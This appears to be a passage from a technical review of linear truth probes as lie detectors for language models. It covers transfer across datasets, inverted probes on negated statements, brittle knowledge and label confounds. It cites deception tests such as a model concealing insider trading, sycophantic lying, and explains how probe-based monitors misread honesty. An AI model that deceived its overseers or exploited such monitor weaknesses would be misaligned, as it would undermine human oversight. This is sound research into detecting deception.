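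*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an extreme case from a real model. The prompt tells Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, and instructs it to deceive rivals but not allies. Jayabahu trained two probes to read the true value, using only ally trials and two different wordings of the instructions. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so the second probe's ranking was almost fully inverted.

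When a probe is at chance on a new dataset, its disagreements with the model are uninformative. In the formula from the previous section, $e_p$ is 0.5, and if the errors are independent, the probe and the answer are both wrong on $0.5\,e_a$ of the statements. The disagreement rate is then $0.5 + e_a - e_a = 0.5$, however accurate the model's answers are. A somewhat better probe doesn't help much. If the probe is right 70% of the time and the model 90%, they disagree on 34% of statements, and the probe is wrong in about four out of five of those cases. An inverted probe would contradict nearly every correct answer, making the model appear to lie often.

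### Training on one dataset and on forty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, documented this failure in models that are now old. The researchers, a different group from the one behind *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained a linear probe for Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA and tested it on eight other datasets. They also asked the model directly whether each answer was correct. Guessing would score 50%.

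| Method | TruthfulQA (% correct) | Eight other datasets (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The probe scores 19 points higher than the model's answers on TruthfulQA but 9 points lower on the other datasets. The TruthfulQA result alone could be mistaken for evidence of hidden knowledge.

Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested them on the eight datasets from the remaining three. Accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 64.8% for the model's own answers. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples in each, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The best probe reached 77.1% in Mistral 7B, far ahead of the model's answers, but 73.9% in Llama 2 13B, only about one percentage point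 ahead.

Liu and colleagues took these results as support for a universal truth direction that separates true from false on any task. The evidence for it is moderate. Adding examples from the test datasets to the training data raised the Llama 2 7B probe's accuracy to 79%, so part of what the probe had to learn was specific to those datasets.

### Different directions for different tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and seven datasets ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to biology and arithmetic. The models wrote their own answers, another language model graded them, and the probe had to predict the grade. The probe was therefore detecting the model's mistakes, which may not be the same as detecting whether a given statement is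 true.

Probes transferred well between similar trivia datasets, but less well when the biology or mathematics datasets were involved. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, and the one pair above 0.7 came from two trivia datasets whose probes transferred well to each other. When the researchers forced each probe to use only a few dimensions of the activation, most pairs shared less than 15% of those dimensions.

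Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates the result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. In Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.2 would suggest two probes have something in common. Cosine similarity also predicted transfer only moderately, with a correlation of 0.59.

Azizian and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from training on several tasks. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted combination of six separate probes also did worse, as did a more complex classifier that could route each input to one of 16 small networks. They also tried resetting the threshold to keep the share of wrong answers that the probe classified as correct below 30% on an unseen task. The most cautious method brought this share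 down to 9% on average, but the probe then classified only 24% of the correct answers as correct.

Later results are mixed too. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) also found perpendicular directions for different datasets, and suggested that the datasets contain different types of error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported claims in one collection of texts and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summarisation, even though the training collection included summaries.

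Some probes, however, transfer very well to new datasets, and shared wording does not explain it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained in 2023 on statements about cities. These probes were 96% and 99% accurate in two Llama 2 models on negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A classifier trained on the same statements about cities, but given only their wording, scored 50%.

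### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps infer too much from transfer tests. A probe may fail on new data because training missed a general direction that does exist. And good transfer doesn't rule out additional directions that work for only one kind of truth. They propose that a model contains directions of every degree of generality, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

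To test this, they assembled statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

They added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then repeated each question with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the expert's option, they counted the new answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user wants false statements in this case, so true ones count as lies.

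In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on held-out items of its own kind. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes also transferred to some existing deception tests, such as one in which the model conceals insider trading. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and the probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

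Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets together. It did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. So one direction worked on all of them, although training on one dataset at a time had not found it. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern of transfer.

It is less clear what this direction represents. A probe that detected only literal truth would be fully inverted on expectation-inverted lying, because the labels there are reversed. The joint probe must also use something else, such as whether a statement fits what the user asked for. The label "lie" is also debatable in the sycophancy data, because a model that switches its answer after hearing from an expert may have changed its mind. The 70B model switched in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct. A model that was honestly weighing the expert's opinion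 would behave the same way.

The gap between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth comes partly from post-training, the stage that turns a model trained only to predict text into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary statements and tested them on sycophancy, before and after this stage. The AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama 70B and from 0.74 to 0.59 in Llama 8B. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they constrained the probe's weights more strongly. They suggest that this shift might explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. An auditor's probe may therefore transfer worse in the chat model people use than in its base model.

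### Comparing directions by their scores

Low cosine similarity was part of the case against a universal direction. Ying and colleagues found that it was near zero even for many pairs of datasets between which probes transferred well. The reason is that ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, while the activations in their data varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. The weights on the remaining dimensions hardly affect the probe's scores, but they do affect the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

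$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' pre-sigmoid scores on that data.

For example, take two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between them, the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998, and the two probes rank statements almost identically.

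For each pair of datasets, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and compared the similarity of the two probes with the AUROC of one probe on the other's dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), against 56% for ordinary cosine. Much of Azizian and colleagues' geometric evidence may therefore come from dimensions that don't matter, but this does not account for the poor transfer they measured.

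The 0.98 is less of a discovery about language models than it seems, because the relationship behind it can be derived mathematically. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later did so. When true and false statements are equally common and the scores are bell-shaped, the AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, as in the calculation above. If a probe trained on the new data separates the two groups very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$. Both rise with $s$ and level off in a similar way, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship held in three models and for unrelated tasks such as classifying gender, with an $R^2$ above 0.93 each time. Calculating the similarity also requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which could be used to measure the probe's accuracy there directly.

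### Does the joint probe show a universal direction?

Ying and colleagues have shown that a probe can fail to transfer even when another direction works on every dataset. The existence of such a direction doesn't show that the model has one general representation of truth. If each task has its own direction, and activations on one task vary little along the directions for the others, adding the directions together gives a probe that works on every task. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this when they added up their seven single-task probes. The sum worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, and both came close to the single-task probes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be such sums.

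A stricter test is to leave a whole domain out of training. Probes still transfer among the five kinds of truth under this test, which is good evidence that the five have something in common, but they fail on sycophantic lying when it is left out. The joint probe was trained on labelled examples of sycophancy, so its success there doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie.

Ying and colleagues also looked for general and specific directions separately. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which worked across the domains. After removing these and others that several domains shared, they could still train probes that worked on one domain and were mostly near chance on the rest. A model can therefore contain both general and specific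 directions, so the question of whether it has one truth direction or many is poorly posed.

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added them to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about +5% and −7%, too little to flip answers reliably. The comparison also favoured the specific directions, because many of them came from factual datasets and the general one was partly trained on sycophancy. Still, the general direction, which detects falsehoods best across domains, did not make the model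 more truthful, so its reading is doubtful evidence of a belief that guides the model's answers.

### Wrong direction or brittle knowledge

A probe may also fail on a new dataset because the model recognises a fact in one wording and not in another, in which case no probe could do well on the new wording. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. They took four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, and altered the text with typos, stray punctuation, the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translation into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements and tested them on other statements altered in the same way, so the experiment tests the model's activations rather than a probe's ability to transfer.

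In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on the original true-false statements and progressively worse as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text less like ordinary writing. Translation also lowered the scores, although the translated text was no less probable under the model. The model's own rating, P(True), declined even faster than the probes' scores. The rate of decline was similar when the test included only exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Negation, which makes many transferred probes fail, did not lower the scores of probes trained on negated statements.

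Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge depends on how closely a statement superficially resembles their training text. That fits the 8B model, where probe and answer scores declined together, but not all the others. Gemma 3 4B's scores barely declined on the true-false statements. Probe scores declined most steeply in Llama 3.1 70B, while larger Llama models' answers held up slightly better than smaller ones'. The 70B model may still have represented the facts in a form that the probes missed, because Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Some typos may also have removed information that any reader would need.

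Retraining the probe on the new data is the best way to tell whether it failed because its direction was wrong or because the model's knowledge is brittle. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives an example of a wrong direction. A probe trained in Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar statements with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model had information that the first probe missed.

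A fuller version of the test also includes the model's own answers, scored by their ranking so that a misplaced threshold doesn't count against them:

| Old probe on new data | Retrained probe | Model's answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | works | good or poor | The old probe used the wrong direction |
| fails | fails | poor | The model's knowledge does not extend to the new data |
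| fails | fails | good | The information is in another layer or position, or is not linear |

The old and new datasets should express the same facts. Otherwise, the probe may fail only because the new dataset is harder. A probe retrained on the new dataset also needs to beat a classifier that sees only the wording, since the probe may have learned a shortcut in that dataset.

A probe and a model's answer can disagree because the model's knowledge is brittle. When the probe reads a bare statement and the model answers a question, the model may treat the same claim as false in one form and true in the other. The form also affects the probe. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the two sets of probe directions were almost perpendicular, and at some layers the bare-statement probes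 became much less accurate when the question was added. Taking the probe's reading and the model's answer from the same prompt, and training the probe on prompts of that form, avoids both problems.

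## Negated and compound statements

One of the simplest tests of a probe is to add the word "not" to a statement. A probe that classifies a statement as true should classify its negation as false. The two versions depend on the same fact and share almost all their words, so if the probe classifies only the affirmative one correctly, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the error. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that formal theories assign degrees of belief to a set of claims that always includes each claim's negation. A probe reading that ignores negation doesn't behave like a belief in this sense, even if it ranks affirmative statements well.

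### An early failure

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in 2023 on LLaMA 30b, now a very old model. They used small neural networks as probes, as Azaria and Mitchell had done, and kept the most accurate of ten for each layer and topic. They trained the probes on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on statements from a seventh. About half of the negated test statements were true, so guessing would score about 50% on them.

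| Test statements | Training data | Layer 52 (% correct) | Layer 56 (% correct) | Layer 60 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | six other topics, affirmative | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated scientific facts | six other topics, affirmative | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated scientific facts | all seven topics, plus negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |

The probes did worse than chance on negated facts. If they had ignored the "not" completely, their accuracy of about 82% would have fallen to about 18%, so the inversion was only partial. Adding 550 labelled negations about companies and the affirmative versions of the scientific facts to the training data raised accuracy to 53–60%. Results for companies were similar, though one of the three probes trained only on affirmative statements stayed slightly above chance.

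Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that coincides with truth only in affirmative statements. They didn't train a probe on the negated scientific facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether LLaMA 30b represented the truth of those statements in some other direction.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second truth direction, one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

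$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation, $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity-dependent one. Among affirmative statements $p$ is always +1, so the two terms change together, and a probe trained on such statements learns their sum, $w = t_G + t_P$.

Suppose that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2. After subtracting the mean, the probe's score is

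$$w \cdot (h - \mu) = \tau\,(1 + 4p)$$

which is $5\tau$ for affirmative statements and $-3\tau$ for negated ones.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +5 | true (correct) |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −5 | false (correct) |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −3 | false (wrong) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +3 | true (wrong) |

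The product $\tau p$ is +1 in both statements that pair Paris with France and −1 in both that pair it with Australia. The polarity-dependent direction therefore tracks whether the city and the country belong together, whether or not the sentence is negated. *How well do truth probes generalise* suggests that some models represent such a "close association" instead of truth.

If the activations also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the probe has an AUROC of 0.999 on affirmative statements and 0.03 on negated ones. A probe that used only $t_G$ would score 0.92 on both. A researcher who compared the two probes on held-out affirmative statements would choose the first, which fails on negated statements.

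Suppose that a model answers every question correctly, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 statements, of which 200 contain a negation. The probe agrees with the model on the 800 affirmative statements and contradicts it on the other 200. Measurement noise is a poor explanation because the probe is confident in these contradictions, with a score of 3 corresponding to a probability of 0.95. The probe's perfect record on affirmative statements also makes it look trustworthy. The auditor could easily conclude that the model asserts the opposite of what it believes whenever it denies something. This mistake matters in practice because an honest denial, such as "I did not delete the file", is a negated statement.

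Real models can come close to this example. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements about new facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements was −0.415, compared with −0.6 in the example. Vicidomini chose the layer using affirmative statements, where the inversion does not appear.

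The obvious remedy is to train on both polarities, because the $t_P$ terms then cancel out. Bürger and colleagues built such a probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it as fitting one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, then training a small classifier on each activation's positions along the two. *Truth is Universal* reports that this probe classified 94% of simple statements correctly. It also detected 95% of lies in 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The labels are important because probes trained without them can learn to detect the word "not".

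### The inversion depends on the layer

Poulis and colleagues traced the two directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B by training a probe at each layer on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and testing it on negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. But on negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and they worked well only from the middle layers on.

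The balance between the two directions changed over the same layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ for about 10%, which is close to the 4-to-1 ratio of squared lengths in the worked example. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues had studied the two-direction structure at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues argue that this structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

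The early probes must detect something like the match between city and country, because they are almost perfect on affirmative statements and almost fully inverted on negated ones. The description of these probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity isn't quite right. Every statement in their training set was affirmative, so polarity alone could not have separated true statements from false ones. The model appears to compute the match first and combine it with the "not" several layers later.

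An auditor could therefore find hundreds of apparent lies at layer 8 and hardly any at layer 20, even with the same model, statements and answers. The best layer in one model may also be a bad choice in another. Vicidomini's inverted direction came from layer 14 of 28.

### More capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the model rather than the probing method. For each of six topics, they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements from eight Llama models, then tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5.

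| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the type of probe made hardly any difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements become more consistent as models become more capable, and that simple probes can find them. To check that the probes weren't creating the direction themselves, they also tested a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 in the trained model but only 0.50 to 0.58 in the copy.

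The trend is plausible, but a threshold of 0.5 is so low that a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 counts as a success even though its classifications are nearly useless. Bao and colleagues also used one layer per model. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. When the two directions have equal length, the affirmative probe's score on negated statements is zero on average, so small differences between topics can move its performance above or below chance. Success on four topics out of six is about what one would expect at such a layer, and a later layer might have given a better result. Layer choice is less likely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failure, since the three layers they probed (52, 56 and 60) are all near the end of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers.

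Models can still represent the word "not". In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found a direction for negation in each of six open models by averaging the difference between negated and affirmative sentences. Subtracting it from Llama 3.1 8B's activations removed the negation from 91% of translations from English into Vietnamese, and adding it negated 95% of affirmative sentences. But judging a negated claim requires a model to combine the "not" with a fact, not just carry it over into another language.

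### Negation errors in the model's answers

A model's answers can also be wrong on negated statements, even when an accurate probe finds the right verdict in its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared how six base models and their post-trained versions judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Two of the base models answered poorly. The table gives AUROCs before and after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The AUROCs are converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores.

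| Reading of negated statements | OLMo 2 7B, before | OLMo 2 7B, after | Apertus 1.5 8B, before | Apertus 1.5 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Model's answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Both base models answered "False" almost every time. A new threshold would have helped OLMo 2 somewhat, but not Apertus, whose scores ranked the statements mostly backwards. Apertus comes close to concealment as Villuri and colleagues define it, because a probe ranks the statements perfectly and the answer margin does not.

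Yet a simpler explanation is that the base models had not learned to use the negation when answering. Laubrock suggests that their answers followed the match between city and country, as the affirmative probe did, though he did not test this for individual statements. This fits Apertus better than OLMo 2, because OLMo 2's answers ranked the statements mostly correctly while the affirmative probe ranked them backwards. Fine-tuning corrected both models' answers, and both sets of training conversations contained thousands of requests to judge whether something was true, so the models seem more likely to have learned to use the negation than to have stopped deceiving.

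Laubrock also tested where the correction took place by copying activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base version. Copying only the layer-12 activations at the statement's tokens closed 82% of the gap between the two models' answers. So fine-tuning had changed how the model represented the negated statement itself, and the base model's later layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, the same operation closed at most 23% of the gap, and most of the change was at the positions after the statement.

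Some recent base models do not have this problem. The Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B base models ranked the negated statements perfectly. The two Gemma 3 base models did worse than their post-trained versions, but they gave little probability to either "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable.

### "And", "or" and counting

Bao and colleagues also tested probes on compound statements in Llama 3.1 8B, after training them on single statements, both affirmative and negated. The probes scored above 0.5 on conjunctions ("A and B") and disjunctions ("A or B") for all six topics, and did notably better on conjunctions for three of them.

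A high AUROC on such statements does not show that the model represents the truth of the whole compound. A conjunction is true if both parts are true, and a disjunction if at least one is. A probe that counted the true parts would therefore score perfectly on either dataset without distinguishing "and" from "or". A probe that detected only whether the second part is true would also do fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 on conjunctions if half of them are true and their parts are true independently and equally often. A stricter test would mix the two datasets and use only pairs with exactly one true part, so that whether a statement is true depends only on the connecting word.

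Poulis and colleagues varied the amount of processing more systematically, with nine tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Example (some reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | recall one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | recall one fact and apply "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | recall two facts and join them | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | count over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
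| F4 | count over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | count for two countries over six cities | Of these cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

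In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect from the early or middle layers for F0 to F3. On the longer counting tasks and on arithmetic, probes could read truth only in later layers, and less clearly. The difficulty began with lists of three cities and changed little with four or five. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the named country without counting.

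Transfer followed the same divide. At layer 25, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negations, conjunctions and the two-city lists but much worse on the longer lists. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic did worse on two-step problems and worse still on three-step problems. Even with training on two-step problems, the AUROC on three-step problems stayed below 0.65. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the longer statements may also have differed in ways unrelated to difficulty.

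Asking the model to assess the statement had mixed effects. A probe trained on bare one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three fact-recall tasks, which rose to 1.0 when the prompts asked for an assessment. A probe trained on two-step equations transferred weakly to the same tasks without that request, but reached 0.96 with it. Probes still did poorly on the harder tasks. Even with "Is the following correct?" in the prompt, a probe trained on three-step equations reached only 0.59 on other three-step equations.

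In control tests, extra words alone did not cause the improvement. The meaningless opening "Green table running bright." changed the probes' directions less than a request for assessment did, and transfer stayed about the same as for bare statements. The prompt also had to end with the word "Answer". Without it, the directions stayed close to those for bare statements, even when the question came first. This may be because the model begins to prepare its reply at that word. If so, a probe placed there partly reads the coming answer, so its agreement with that answer is less independent evidence.

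Poulis and colleagues found the same limits on harder tasks in three other models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They didn't record the models' answers, so we can't tell from their results how often probes and answers would disagree. But a probe validated on simple facts could easily contradict correct answers about counts or sums, especially if the model writes out intermediate steps that aren't part of the probe's input.

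### What a successful negation test establishes

If a probe classifies both statements and their negations correctly, it is not relying only on associations between words. Mistakes about negation then can't explain most of its disagreements with the model on similar statements. This holds only for the layer and prompt that the researchers tested. They also need to report accuracy alongside AUROC, because AUROC does not reveal a misplaced threshold.

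Levinstein and Herrmann found with their 550 examples that including some negated statements in the training data doesn't guarantee success. A probe that performs well on simple negations may still judge a model's own answers poorly. Bao and colleagues trained a probe on affirmative and negated statements and applied it to trivia answers that Llama 3.1 8B had generated by random sampling. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 55.3% of all the answers. These figures imply that about 80% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but that it also accepted nearly two thirds of all the wrong answers. Because the answers were sampled randomly, even a correct rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the model believed something other than what it wrote.

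Success also does not show which property the probe detects, since other properties besides truth reverse under negation. People who accept a common misconception also reject its negation, so a probe for popular opinion would also pass the test. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a co-author likewise accepted that $t_G$ might be a combination of other features, and that only tests on many more kinds of data could make this unlikely.

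## Properties that coincide with truth in the training data

A probe for popular opinion would pass not only a negation test but also most tests of accuracy, since researchers tend to use facts that nobody disputes. Levinstein and Herrmann turned this worry into a general argument about probes trained on labelled statements:

1. Training adjusts the probe to predict the labels, which match truth only where the researchers have labelled correctly.
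2. Researchers can label a statement correctly only if its truth value is clear to them. This leaves out disputed and ambiguous claims, such as "France is hexagonal".
3. Among the clear statements, truth coincides or nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or accepted by scientists.
4. A probe that detects one of these properties will be about as accurate on the training and test data as a probe that detects truth.
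5. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which property the probe detects.

They compare this to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and may have learned to recognise the background. The remedy there is to photograph a cow on a beach. An equivalent for truth is harder to find because nobody can label a statement whose truth value is unknown.

Azaria and Mitchell's dataset illustrates the second premise. Two annotators checked the scientific facts, and the researchers removed 48 that at least one annotator had questioned. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed statements on which truth and common acceptance might have differed. Some of the remaining labels seem to reflect common belief. For example, the dataset includes "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which Levinstein and Herrmann point out is not unambiguously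 true. On mislabelled statements like this, a probe for common belief would score better than a probe for truth.

Suppose that truth and common belief agree on 990 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that perfectly detects common belief is then 99% accurate on the test. An auditor uses it to check a model's answers about 100 popular misconceptions, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice". The model correctly rejects 90 of them, but the probe accepts all 100, so the probe is wrong in all 90 disagreements. If the auditor relied on the 99% figure, they would conclude that the model believes these 90 misconceptions and denies them when asked.

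### A probe trained without labels

If the trouble starts with the labels, one remedy is to do without them. Burns and colleagues did this with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). For each yes-no question they wrote a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$), and recorded the activation at the end of each text. To hide which text ended in "Yes", they subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a linear probe $p$ to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

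$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence loss pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is, so those outputs can't be read as the model's degrees of belief.

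Neither loss determines which answers are true and which are false. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning those labels against the correct answers and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model were likely to have this consistency. They also tried to create a gap between a model's knowledge and its answers by starting the prompt with several questions answered wrongly. This had a marked effect only in UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the accuracy of the answers may have fallen because the prompt's format was unusual, rather than because the model imitated the wrong answers. The gap therefore isn't clear evidence that the model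 knew better than it answered.

The CCS losses contributed little to accuracy. A simpler method, which does not require consistency, takes the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

### Why coherence does not single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many properties besides truth are consistent in the way CCS requires. For any proposition, its probability and that of its negation add up to 1. If the proposition is "$x$ is true and has property $P$", its negation is "$x$ is false or lacks $P$", so

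$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

This holds for every property $P$, including being commonly believed. A probe that output the first probability for a statement and the second for its negation would have zero consistency loss without detecting truth.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the probe would need one criterion for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Suppose it applied "true and commonly believed" to both, and $x$ is true but not commonly believed. The probe would output 0 for $x$, because few people believe it, and 0 for its negation, because it is false. This gives the maximum consistency loss of 1, so CCS would penalise this property wherever it differed from truth. But CCS would not penalise the simpler property of being commonly believed. If most people believe $x$, most people reject its negation, so the outputs are 1 and 0. The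 same is true of the opinions of any person or group with consistent views, so the conclusion still holds.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general result. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then

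$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [\,h - (1 - (1 - h))\,]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0$$

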